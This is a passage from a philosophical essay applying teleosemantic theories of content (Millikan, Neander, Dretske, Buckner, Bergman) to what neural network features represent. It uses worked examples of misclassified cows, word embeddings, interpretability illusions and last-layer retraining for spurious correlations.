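- If it correlated perfectly with "horse or cow at night", the network would label 990 correctly and get every cow at night wrong.
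- If it already correlates perfectly with the plain outline, as assumed above, there is nothing to strengthen and the figure stays at 972.

Weakening the correlations supports the same conclusion. Each time the feature stops agreeing with "horse", the network labels one fewer input correctly. The same usually happens when the feature stops agreeing with the disjunction, but in eight of the 978 cases the network labels one more input correctly, because the feature no longer activates on a cow at night. So the feature represents horses and was wrong about the eight cows.

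The error reading depends on assigning one content to the feature for all the pictures, which is reasonable as long as the later layers respond to it in the same way at any hour, as they do here. A defender of the broad-content reading could object that at night the feature carries almost no information about horses. Of the 60 night pictures, 50 show horses, so a night picture already has an 83 per cent chance of showing one, and an activation raises that only to 85 per cent. The objection is fair, because Millikan's answer about infected flies requires the producer to be sensitive to what it represents. But the network has no separate feature for the night, and over the whole set an activation raises the chance of a horse from 50 to 96 per cent.

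### One use or many

The philosopher Paul Pietroski devised a case against consumer-based theories. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would eagerly approach a crowd of them to see a red flag. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red.

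Papineau replies that the objection relies on imagining a more complex creature than the story describes. If the state does nothing except keep the kimu away from snorf, it isn't absurd to say that it represents safety from them. If the kimu's visual system also helped them find apples and avoid blood, success at all these tasks might well depend on a common condition, redness, and the consumer-based theory would then give the answer Pietroski wants.

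The same reply changes the verdict on the cows. Suppose that the classifier must also recognise donkeys and deer, and that its later layers combine the feature with others for antlers, horns and long ears. An activation is now useful whenever the picture shows a large, plain, four-legged outline, because other features help to decide which animal it is. Similarly, Papineau holds that edge detectors in human vision represent edges because later mechanisms, which go on to represent whole objects, use their outputs in ways that suit edges. Shea likewise expects a state that feeds many kinds of processing to represent a perceptual property. With these later layers, the network answered "horse" because it failed to detect the cows' horns in the dark, and all the theories could agree that the feature itself was correct.

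So the numbers in the table don't settle what a feature represents, even for someone who has chosen a theory. One also has to know what uses the feature, and in a network this can be hard to say. A frog's eyes and tongue are easy to tell apart, but every layer between a network's input and output both receives and sends signals. Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of this worry about brains. In a huge network of neurons, it seems one could describe any neuron's firing as a signal, as the receipt of a signal or as the sending of another, depending on how one divides up the network.

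Artiga answers that neuroscientists find evidence for one division over another. Two regions of the brain respond to faces, and researchers disagree about which passes its results to the other. Some patients with damage to the supposed first stage can still recognise that something is a face, which counts against that order. He grants that one may need to argue such questions case by case. In an artificial network, the order of the layers is plain from the design and one can trace every connection, but the consumer of the horse feature might still be the next layer, a group of units several layers on, or everything up to the output. Papineau's idea of specific functions favours a small consumer, because he assigns the frog's signal to the prey-catching system and not to the larger system that also swallows. For a feature early in a deep network, choosing a small consumer will usually favour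 contents such as edges and outlines over ones such as horses.

### Errors without malfunction

Nothing in the network broke down when it responded to the cows at night. If misrepresentation required a breakdown, this network would not have misrepresented its input, and the same would be true of almost every other case that interests researchers. Neander used similar reasoning in 1995 to argue that when a healthy frog snaps at a little black thing that isn't a fly, the snap should not count as an error, because the frog's detection mechanism has not malfunctioned.

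Papineau thinks this rests on the mistaken assumption that a healthy animal's traits can't fail just because the environment is unhelpful. Shea also separates misrepresentation from malfunction. On his view, a fault in an earlier component can cause misrepresentation, but misrepresentation can also occur when every component works as designed and the environment differs from the one in which the behaviour was stabilised. On Millikan's theory, no fault is necessary because a signal is false if it occurs without the condition that explains its consumer's past success. A healthy frog's signal can be false, for example, when an experimenter triggers it by rolling a pellet.

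The condition need not hold most of the time either. Fertilising eggs is the function of sperm, even though nearly all of them die without doing it. This matters for the eight cows because they were in the training data, and the network got them wrong there too. Although they were part of its ordinary environment, they were not part of what made its answers succeed, which is all that counts on Millikan's view.

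Neander's later theory allows a system to misrepresent while it is working properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a healthy person whose "red" state misrepresents because a colour-contrast illusion produces it when nothing red is there. A network could make a similar error. Suppose the horse feature adds up evidence from parts of a picture, and a photograph of a fence beside a water trough happens to give the same total as a plain four-legged outline. If training favoured the response to outlines and photographs like this one played no role, the activation is wrong even though the network is working properly. Neander and Millikan therefore agree that a working network can misrepresent, but they still disagree about the cows at night because they assign the feature different contents.

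An example of a true malfunction is a memory fault that reverses the sign of one of the feature's weights, so that the feature becomes active on empty fields. Both theories would count those activations as errors, because the fault changes what the feature does without changing the history that gave it a function.

Egan argues that one can distinguish mistakes from malfunctions without any history of selection. If scientists interpret a device as an adder, it makes a mistake when it goes from the states for 57 and 43 to the state for 99. If severe damage leaves it in a state that stands for no number, it malfunctions instead. The standard comes from the mathematical function and the mapping between physical states and numbers. This works well for a network trained on modular addition, but not for the horse feature, because no independently understood mathematical function picks out horses.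 The obvious candidate is the function that the network's weights define, but a network on working hardware always computes that function. Saying that it was wrong about a cow therefore requires another standard, which function-based theories take from the history of training.

### Contents about words

Whether the feature represents horses also depends on the task. The classifier's later layers succeed when the animal in the picture is a horse. A network that learns from text has a different measure of success, so a consumer-based theory should give it different contents. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies the theory to one such case, word2vec, an algorithm from 2013 that trains a small network to predict which words occur together. The training produces word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that each stand for a word inside a program.

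In a common version of word2vec, each word has one vector for itself and another for its role as a neighbour of other words. To estimate the probability that two words are neighbours in the text, the network multiplies the first word's own vector by the second word's neighbour vector, number by number, and adds up the products. It converts the total *x* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so a total of 2 gives about 0.88 and −2 gives about 0.12. Training raises the total for pairs that are neighbours in the text and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs.

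The natural candidate for the consumer here is the step that turns a word's vector into a prediction. It succeeds if the word occurs near the words it predicts. The vector for "horse" may yield high probabilities for "saddle" and "stable", and these predictions are good if "horse" often occurs near those words. Whether horses wear saddles matters only if it affects what people write. On Millikan's rule, the vector therefore represents something about the word "horse", not the animal.

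This agrees with Mallory's conclusion that the descriptive contents of word embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Mallory classes embeddings as what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe how things are and direct what to do at the same time. A word's vector can describe the contexts in which the word appears and also direct the network to predict them. Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's requirement that changes in a representation correspond to changes in its content. For example, a slightly different vector for "horse" would represent a correspondingly different set of contexts.

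This account allows a vector to misrepresent a word. Suppose a rare word occurs only three times in the training text, each time near "violin" by accident. Its vector will represent it as belonging with words about music, which is false of the word's general use. But if the content concerns only the training text, the vector is correct, and the researcher was wrong to expect it to capture general use. The horse feature raised the same choice between a narrower content that allows errors and a content that fits the data.

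Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. A researcher may find a direction in these vectors that separates words for animals from words for tools and label it "animal", but the content of the whole vector doesn't settle what that direction represents. On a consumer-based theory, that depends on what the prediction step gains from the direction, which might be the information that words at one end tend to occur near "fed" and "wild". The consumer can also change. If engineers use the finished vectors in a program that identifies the animals in veterinary records, and train that program on whether its answers are right, its success depends on animals as well as on words.

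Another argument for contents about the world is that language models arrange words so that the relations between them resemble relations between things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment by Abdou and colleagues in which models trained on text had similar patterns of activation for words for similar colours. The match with human colour perception was modest but statistically significant. Williams argues that such a match is not enough, because structural matches are almost everywhere. The model also has to exploit the match in a way that explains its success. Otherwise the match with colours may be a by-product of a match with something else, such as how people use colour words, that explains the model's performance more directly. A language model could still represent colours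 if its success at some task depends on the colours themselves.

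## Can training history settle what a feature represents outside the training distribution?

The invented training set of 1,000 pictures included ten of cows at night, and the feature's response to eight of them raised the loss. Suppose instead that the engineers had no pictures of cows at night. Of the 500 horses, 450 appear by day and 50 at night, and the feature is still active on 490 of the 500. All 500 cows now appear by day, and the feature is active on ten of them, which have plain coats. After training, someone shows the network a cow at night, and the feature becomes active.

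"Horse" agrees with the feature on 980 of the 1,000 training pictures (490 horses that activate it and 490 cows that don't). "Horse or cow at night" agrees with it on the same 980, because no training picture shows a cow at night. The two contents therefore have the same correlation with the feature. The gradient doesn't distinguish them either, since it is a sum over the training pictures. Shea's test also favors neither content, because the network would label all 1,000 pictures correctly if the feature correlated perfectly with either condition.

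A function-based theory can still favor "horse" over "horse or cow at night" based on what explains the network's successes in training. Whenever the answer "horse" was correct, the picture showed a horse. Adding "or cow at night" does not improve the explanation, because no cow at night ever contributed to a success. The training history as a whole therefore counts against the disjunction, although no single training event does.

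This helps less when the rival interpretation is not an artificial disjunction. Suppose the training pictures also included no donkeys or zebras. "Horse" and "member of the horse family" would then explain the same successes about equally well, and a photograph of a zebra would raise the original question again.

### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's 1981 proposal seems to fit this case because it says that learning fixes a state's content and that errors begin afterwards. As Cummins explains in *Covariance III*, his book chapter on Dretske, the proposal says that a state carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability of a horse, given the state, is 1. Conditions during learning are supposed to be good enough to meet this standard, so the learner comes to rely on the state. Later, in worse conditions, something other than a horse triggers the state, and the learner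 falsely concludes that a horse is present.

The horse feature does not meet this standard. It is active on 500 training pictures, and 490 of them show horses, so the probability of a horse when the feature is active is 0.98. The probability is 1 for two other conditions, "horse or plain-coated cow" and "large four-legged outline with no visible patches". A patched cow whose patches are invisible in the dark meets the second condition but not the first. The feature's activation on that cow is an error if the feature represents "horse or plain-coated cow" and correct if it represents the outline. So the strict rule excludes "horse" but doesn't settle whether the feature misrepresented the cow.

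*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) argues that Dretske faces a dilemma. His strict standard gives fairly definite contents, but real learners hardly ever meet it, because they make mistakes while they learn and even experts keep improving for decades. If he relaxes the standard, too many properties qualify. A bird's signal for prey may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and each of these also correlates with the reward of eating. Similarly, a standard of 0.98 would admit "horse", but also "horse or cow at night" and "member of the horse family".

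### A cow at night during training

Fodor's main objection to Dretske was that a cow at night would have activated the state during learning too. This can't be tested in a person, but it can often be tested in a network, because engineers often save copies of the weights during training. They could show a cow at night to a copy from shortly before the end of training, without changing its weights. The feature would almost certainly respond as it does in the finished network, because the weights are nearly the same, so Fodor is right about what would have happened during learning.

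But showing the network a picture is different from training on it. When training has settled, the corrections from the 1,000 pictures almost cancel out. Suppose we then add a picture of a cow at night, labeled "cow", and the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.95. If the feature feeds only the "horse" output, the correction is proportional to the gap between that probability and the correct value. The gap is 0.95 for this cow, compared with 0.02 for a horse to which the network gives 0.98. Since the other corrections nearly cancel, the next step will weaken the feature's response to the cow. Fodor's account stops when the cow activates the feature and leaves out what learning would have done next.

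The result then depends on whether the earlier layers can distinguish the animals in the dark. If the cow's horns are visible, the feature may stop responding to cows at night. If nothing in the picture distinguishes the two animals, weakening the response also makes the network worse at recognising horses. The corrections from the horses then grow until they balance those from the cows. The response to eight cows survived this way in the earlier version of the example. The result may also depend on how many cows the engineers add and when, and training from the beginning might produce a network with no feature that clearly matches the original. Since many training runs are possible and their outcomes differ, Dretske would need a reason to let one of them determine what the feature represents.

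Labels raise another difficulty. Fodor objected that Dretske's reply relies on what the teacher intended. In an ordinary classifier, a file of labels replaces the teacher, and it has the same effect on training whatever anyone intended. But the file contains no label for a cow at night. To claim that such a picture would have been labelled "cow", we have to consider what the labellers could have seen and what they wanted the network to do, so their intentions matter again for inputs outside the training data. The difficulty is less serious for a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, because the next frame is the correct answer.

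### Magnetic bacteria in the wrong hemisphere

In 1986 Dretske discussed a natural case in which an organism's surroundings change after selection has shaped it. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that swim north also swim down, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for them. *Migration rate of mud bacteria as a function of magnetic field strength* describes this behaviour at Woods Hole in Massachusetts, where the field is so steep that bacteria separated from the mud soon return to it. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have their magnets reversed and swim south, which also takes them down, away from the oxygen. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims up into the oxygen and dies.

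Cummins describes the function of the magnets in two ways. On the "liberal" description, they indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, so the moved bacterium misrepresents that direction. On the "conservative" description, they indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, which they still do correctly after the move and would do even with a bar magnet held beside the bacterium. Only a fault, such as a loss of polarity in the magnets or something that stopped them from turning, could then cause an error.

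In the bacterium's home waters, the direction of the field was also the direction of oxygen-free water, just as "horse" and "horse or cow at night" applied to the same training pictures. Machine-learning researchers would call the move to the other hemisphere a distribution shift, a change in the kind of inputs a system receives. The function-based theories differ on this case for the same reasons they differed on the frog. Millikan's rule implies that the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water, because swimming towards it helped earlier bacteria survive. Neander's implies that they represent the direction of the field, because oxygen has no effect on a magnet.

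Real bacteria are more complicated than the one in the philosophers' example. In laboratories, they swim along the magnetic field in response to high oxygen levels, so their behaviour depends on oxygen as well as the field. Researchers have also found bacteria in New England that swim south. The example is still useful as a thought experiment, but it can't settle what real bacteria represent.

Dretske thought that such a simple organism gives no good reason to prefer the liberal description. He imagined a more complex one that also has a temperature sensor, which is useful because surface water is usually warmer. An internal state changes the organism's direction when either the magnets or the temperature sensor responds. This state reliably goes with the direction of oxygen-free water, so Dretske takes that to be its content. It does not reliably go with the field or with temperature, since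 a change in either can cause it. Someone could still insist that it represents "a change in the field or a change in temperature". Dretske answers that if the organism can learn to use new cues, there is no fixed list of cues for the state to represent.

The argument partly carries over to networks. A horse feature that responds to an outline in one picture, a mane in another and hooves in a third is harder to describe as an outline feature. But once engineers freeze the weights, the list of cues is fixed, however long, so the feature could again represent "any of these cues".

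Cummins also points out that having several cues counts against contents nearer than the horse in the causal chain, such as the outline or the mane, but not against alternatives at the same distance, so it doesn't help with the disjunction problem. If both mice and shrews trigger a state, the argument can't show that the state represents mice alone. Nor can it show that a state represents horses alone if cows also trigger it at night. Cummins adds that Dretske's argument makes no use of functions, because its only reason for rejecting the conservative description is that the state would not correlate reliably with any nearer cause, even in ideal conditions.

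### Content as the direction of correction

Buckner develops a suggestion from the same Dretske paper into a theory in which a state's content depends on how the state is likely to change, rather than on its history. On this theory, if the state changes at all, the system's own error correction makes it systematically likely to track a certain property better in the system's actual environment, and the state represents that property.

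He illustrates the process with a plastic decoy that activates an animal's "duck" state. Because of earlier learning, the state leads the animal to expect feathers and quacking. When the decoy doesn't quack, the animal changes how much weight it gives each cue, perhaps giving more to quacking and less to floating. Changes that reduce later prediction errors tend to last. If the process is on course to make the state track ducks, the state already represents ducks, and its response to the decoy was a mistake.

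This can look circular, because whether a state is in error depends on its content, which in turn depends on how errors are corrected. Buckner replies that the animal detects its error about the decoy by comparing the sensations it predicted with those it received, which requires neither knowledge of the state's content nor information from the future. He also denies that every correction is automatically right. A bad one causes further failed predictions, which lead to further changes.

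Buckner uses a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning, to show how a mechanism could do this. The model is a network that learns to predict its next input and has fewer units in the middle than at either end. It has to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes, and the shortage of units forces it to merge patterns that lead to the same one. Such a network would tend to merge horses and cows seen at night if they always led to the same later inputs, but would tend to separate them if the animals often walked into the light and turned out to be different.

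Buckner's three-year-old daughter called the first tiger she saw a "big kitty". She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so there was no earlier period when her "cat" state responded only to cats. Buckner says the state still represented cats, because children reliably learn to make the distinction and her mistake is hard to explain otherwise. A reviewer asked why the state might not develop into one for tigers instead. Buckner accepts that it could in some circumstances, and that a state halfway between the two might split, but he says what the state represents depends on which change is by far the most likely.

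The theory also suggests experiments in which only one of two possible contents applies. Researchers disputed for years whether some animals represent what a rival can see or only the direction of the rival's gaze. In earlier experiments on ravens, the rival's gaze was visible whenever it could see the food, so the results fit both views. Buckner, Bugnyar and Reber taught ravens to use a peephole to watch an experimenter hide food, which the ravens then stole. Later, each raven hid its own food in a room with an open peephole while a loudspeaker next door played raven sounds. No rival was in view, yet the ravens hid their food as they did when a rival was watching. Buckner concludes that they had represented seeing all along, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

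### Networks that are still learning and networks that are frozen

Frogs that keep snapping at pellets, however often the pellets turn out not to be food, lack the kind of content that Buckner's theory describes. Bacteria that can't change their response to the magnetic field lack it too. Buckner allows that these frogs and bacteria may have a simpler kind of content, which comes from evolution or basic conditioning. His theory therefore does not imply that the moved bacterium made an error involving the more demanding kind of content.

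Suppose a network is learning from video, and its horse feature becomes active on a cow at night. The network predicts that the next frames will show a mane and a plain flank, but the animal walks under a lamp and the frames show horns and patches. The prediction error changes the weights that activate the feature. If many such corrections would reliably bring the feature closer to tracking horses, the theory supports treating the activation as an error, because of where learning was heading. This holds even if the network had never received a cow at night before and nothing in its past training had distinguished "horse" from "horse or cow at night".

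The classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pictures does not qualify, even while it is learning, because Buckner excludes supervised learning. In supervised learning, an external signal marks the system's answers right or wrong, so a programmer does the work that the theory is supposed to explain. This argument resembles Fodor's complaint about the teacher. It applies less clearly to language models, which learn in pretraining by predicting existing text.

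Freezing the weights removes the capacity for correction. The words "if the state changes at all" don't seem to cover what would happen if engineers resumed training, because Buckner's verdict on frogs suggests that the capacity has to belong to the system as it is. Otherwise frogs would have contents too, since someone could imagine adding a learning mechanism to a frog. Suppose engineers copy the video network and freeze one copy. Both copies respond identically to the next cow at night, but only the copy that is still learning has the kind of content that could make its response an error. Buckner could defend this result by pointing out that the theory is meant to help predict how a system responds to evidence of its mistakes, and the copies differ in that. A frozen language model is a less clear case, because it may respond to a correction within a conversation. But its weights stay the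 same, so the feature is unchanged when the next conversation begins.

Buckner also assigns these contents to states of whole agents, not to parts of a computational system. Applying the theory to one feature in the middle of a network therefore extends it, and requires showing that the network's error correction acts on that feature in a stable direction.

Buckner's theory has trouble with mistakes that a system can never correct. If the camera records nothing at night that separates horses from cows, and the animals never walk into the light, the feature won't come to separate them through further learning. The theory then gives no reason to think that the feature represents horses alone. On consumer-based theories, it still could, because the answer "horse" succeeds only when the animal is a horse. Buckner accepted the consequence when a reviewer raised a similar worry. He thinks researchers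 should not assign contents that depend on distinctions the system couldn't learn to make even with good evidence of its errors.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, gives a reason to doubt this. Objects may turn out to have no colours, in which case our experiences of colour misrepresent them in the same way every time. Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this possibility. The argument also seems to threaten Buckner's theory, because learning can't correct an error that never causes a wrong prediction. Someone who finds it obvious that such errors are possible will reject the link between error and correction, though someone interested in how a network behaves may not mind a theory that rules them out.

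Another problem is that the same feature would change in different ways depending on where the network is used. If the video network goes to a farm where lamps light the yard, its errors will push the feature towards representing horses. If it goes to a transport company that films only the outlines of animals through a screen, the feature may come to represent outlines. Shea objected to forward-looking functions on the grounds that too many effects would persist in some circumstances or other. Buckner answers part of this objection by considering only the system's actual environment, but a feature's content then depends on where people install the network.

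### Preferring the more natural property

Choosing the simpler interpretation makes the answer depend on vocabulary, because vocabulary affects whether "horse" seems simpler than "horse or cow at night". The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date fits "green" and "grue" equally well. Saul Kripke described a function called "quus" that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and different results otherwise. A person who has only added numbers below 57 has a record that fits both functions.

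Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, shows that function-based theories face the same problem. Every past success of the frog's signal fits both "insect" and "insect before a certain future time, or pellet after it". The philosopher Manolo Martínez raises a related problem with a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. We may want to say that the frog's signal has a content here, but past successes don't determine how its meaning extends to the speck, because no frog could ever catch it. A cow at night is a milder case, since the network could have learned to label it correctly if the picture contains enough information.

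Bergman thinks defenders of these theories can require a new case to resemble past successes in a natural respect, and leave it to other philosophers to explain what makes a resemblance natural. This seems fair, because everyone who generalises from experience needs to distinguish natural resemblances from others. Without that distinction, we couldn't say that a network labelling a new horse "horse" had generalised correctly either.

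The distinction excludes "horse or cow at night", but it doesn't settle whether the feature misrepresented the cow. "Horse" is a natural category, and so, in its own way, is a large four-legged outline with no visible patches. The outline may be the simpler property for an image network, which receives pixels and has no direct access to an animal's species. Appealing to what is simple for the network therefore tends to favour the broad-content or misuse reading, while natural kinds of animal favour the error reading. We need a further argument to decide which sort of simplicity matters.

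### Accepting more than one content

Bergman suggests that this choice may not always be necessary. A theory is semantically indeterminate if a representation meets the theory's conditions for having several contents. Bergman calls the set of these contents the representation's "indeterminacy profile" and argues that this set may accurately describe the representation. The frog's signal could have both "speck" and "insect" in its profile.

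Training history can give a feature several contents and still rule out others. The horse feature's profile might include "horse" and "plain four-legged outline", but not "tree", because trees played no part in the successes that training preserved. An activation on an empty field would be wrong under every content in the profile. The cow at night has the right outline but is not a horse, so on Bergman's view the activation is correct in one respect and mistaken in another, and correctness is a matter of degree.

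The contents in a profile also serve different purposes. Bergman says that the frog's signal is a better indicator of specks than of insects, but that the frog's behaviour makes more sense if the object is an insect. The changed set of pictures allows a similar rough comparison. This again assumes that the feature is active exactly when a plain outline is visible and that the network answers "horse" exactly when the feature is active.

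| Possible content | Present when the feature is active | Answer "horse" correct when the feature is active and the content is present |
|---|---|---|
| Plain outline | 500 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Horse | 490 of 500 | 490 of 490 |

A researcher who wants to know what information the feature carries has reason to call it an outline feature, while one who wants to explain why the network succeeds has reason to call it a horse feature. Bergman thinks such differences in purpose may explain why scientists assign a feature a single, definite content even if the underlying facts are indeterminate. The choice would be partly practical, but the profile would limit which contents they could choose.

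Critics may object that a representation is either true or false, so it can't be partly correct in this way. Bergman replies that correctness need not be the same as truth, but admits that he must then explain how we call sentences true. He also recognises that a loose theory allows representations to have contents that hardly anyone would accept, such as an image on the frog's retina. The equivalent for a network would be a pattern of pixels.

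Using profiles for unfamiliar inputs raises a more specific difficulty. Bergman says that the contents in a profile complement one another, which is plausible in a pond where nearly every speck is an insect. But when the experimenter rolls in a pellet, some of the contents are accurate and others are not, and the same is true of the horse feature's contents at night. An indeterminate theory is therefore least informative in the cases that started the dispute. It may still be right, since past events may leave the matter open, but a researcher who reports that a feature misrepresented an input would then have to say which content they are assuming.

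### Features that seem to change their meaning

This problem arises in practice when researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest a single, simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. The same happened with directions in the model's activation space. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of the model's activations and partly to the fact that common collections of text cover only narrow slices of possible English.

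The neuron's weights and training history were the same for both collections, so on a theory that bases content on training history, its content stayed the same and only its label changed. The result also doesn't show that the neuron misrepresented the sentences in the second collection. It may have represented something complex that looked simple in a narrow sample, as a feature for plain outlines would look like a horse feature in a sample where most of the plain outlines are horses.

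Later work tested whether labels still hold when the data changes. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. No single feature could fit the training examples. About 20 together could, and they also worked on new examples from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse on requests from other sources. A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, remained nearly perfect on new requests from both the

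 same sources and other sources.

The probe's success indicates that the activations still carried information about harmful intent after the shift. The reason the 20 features did worse is less clear. They may have represented harmful intent, or parts of it, and misrepresented some of the new requests. Or they may have represented narrower properties, such as particular topics or phrasings, that went with harmful intent only in the original examples. In that case, the features were correct about the new requests, and the error was in the rule the researchers had built from them.

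## Does a feature that relies on a spurious correlate misrepresent?

The last layer of a network can produce wrong answers from correct features, just as a rule that researchers build from such features can. Suppose a classifier learned to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stood on grass. When given a photograph of an empty meadow, it activates one of its features and outputs "cow". On the error reading, the feature represents cows, which the network detects by way of grass, so the feature misrepresents the meadow. On the misuse reading, the feature correctly represents grass, but the last layer wrongly treats grass as sufficient for the label "cow".

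### Two networks with the same wrong answers

A very simple network might have a single useful feature, which is active when the picture shows grass, and answer "cow" whenever it is active. A cow on grass and an empty meadow then produce the same activation, so no change to the last layer could make the network tell them apart. On consumer-based theories, the feature represents cows and is wrong about the meadow, because the answer "cow" was correct in training only when a cow was there. On producer-based theories, the feature represents grass. The case for this is stronger than it was for the horse's outline, because the horse causes the outline in the picture but the cow doesn't cause the grass.

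Suppose another network has both a grass feature and a feature for a cow's body. Let *g* be 1 if the grass feature is active and 0 otherwise, and define *b* the same way for the body feature. The last layer computes the score 3*g* + 2*b* − 2.5 and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The final column gives the score after engineers replace the weights 3 and 2 with 0 and 5.

| Picture | *g* | *b* | Original score | New score |
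|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Empty meadow | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Cow on a beach | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

With the original weights, this network gives the same answers as the simpler one, including both mistakes. If nearly all the training pictures showed cows on grass or empty beaches, those weights produced few errors in training. The new weights remove both mistakes, although the two features respond to every picture exactly as before.

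This makes the misuse reading attractive but doesn't establish it, because new weights can also remove a mistake by ignoring a feature that was in error. Shea's test favours the error reading, since the original weights would give the right answer for all four pictures if the grass feature tracked cows perfectly. The misuse reading becomes much stronger if the later layers also use the grass feature for other answers, such as "sheep" and "tennis court". Grass is common to these uses, so consumer-based theories then imply, as producer-based ones do, that the feature represents grass.

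The choice between the error and misuse readings therefore depends on whether the network encodes the proper property (here, the presence of a cow) in some other internal state, and on what the later layers use the feature for. The error reading is most plausible if the feature is the network's only sign of a cow and serves only to produce the answer "cow". If the network detects cows separately and also uses the feature for other purposes, the misuse reading is most plausible.

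### Animals in unfamiliar places

Real classifiers make mistakes of this kind. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. It recognised a cow in an alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. For another cow by the sea, its closest label was "mammal".

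They also trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, and tested it on new pictures from the same cameras and on pictures from nine other locations. It misclassified 19.06 per cent of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.04 per cent at the new ones. With pictures cropped to the animal for both training and testing, the error rates were 8.14 and 19.56 per cent. Cropping cut the gap from about 22 percentage points to about 11, which suggests that the surroundings contributed to the extra errors at new locations. But the error rate there was still more than twice the rate at familiar locations, so lighting, camera angle and the strip of background left in the crop may matter too.

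The Waterbirds dataset isolates the effect of the background. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of places, so that about 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and about 95 per cent of the landbirds over land, leaving only 240 mismatched pictures out of 4,795. A network that relies on the background will therefore do well in training but badly on mismatched pictures, such as a duck in a forest.

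Both datasets measure outputs, so an error rate of 41 per cent could come either from a feature that wrongly signals a coyote or from a correct feature for desert scrub that the last layer weights too heavily.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, investigated where in the network the mistakes arose. They trained a network normally on each dataset, kept all its layers except the last, and fitted a new last layer to a small set of examples in which the spurious correlate no longer predicted the label. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and correlate where the network did worst.

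| Task | Spurious correlate | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The earlier layers computed the same activations as before, so on Waterbirds they must have already carried enough information about the bird. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training set, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, as one would expect if the old last layer had benefited from backgrounds that matched the birds.

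Another experiment, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is harder for the error reading to explain. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. Its accuracy was 38.4 per cent on the worst group of ordinary test pictures and 94 per cent when the same birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5 per cent. So the first network could recognise the birds almost as well as the second, but misleading backgrounds outweighed what it detected. Its score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In the cow example, the scores for grass and for a body add up in the same way.

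The network therefore meets the condition that it carries the proper property separately. It probably also meets the condition about other uses, because its weights came from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where features for water and trees could help with categories other than birds. The misuse reading best explains this network, although nobody traced the uses of each background feature. Someone who thinks that only the latest stage of training determines a feature's function could still argue that the water features had come to signal waterbirds.

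Pretraining on ImageNet also limits what the result shows about other networks, because the bird features may have come from the pretraining and merely survived the later training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. In the most extreme version, the top digit predicted the label perfectly in training, and the networks then got every picture in the worst group wrong. When the bottom half showed another handwritten digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could still predict the right label with high accuracy.

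### Networks that a new last layer does not repair

A new last layer recovered the vehicle poorly when the bottom half of the picture showed a car or a truck and the digit at the top predicted the label perfectly in training. This network resembles the one whose only useful feature is for grass, since its activations seem to carry little information about the vehicle that a last layer could use. That removes the main support for the misuse reading, but it doesn't by itself establish the error reading, because "car" and the digit that always accompanied it explain the network's successes in training equally well. When the digit disagreed with the vehicle in 1 per cent of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained and tested on pictures without the digit.

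Kirichenko and colleagues also report a case in which retraining the last layer helped only partly. When an image has the shape of one category and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with their original texture removed raised this to 34.0 per cent, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 per cent. So some of the preference for texture was in the last layer, but much of it seems to come from features that a new last layer could not correct.

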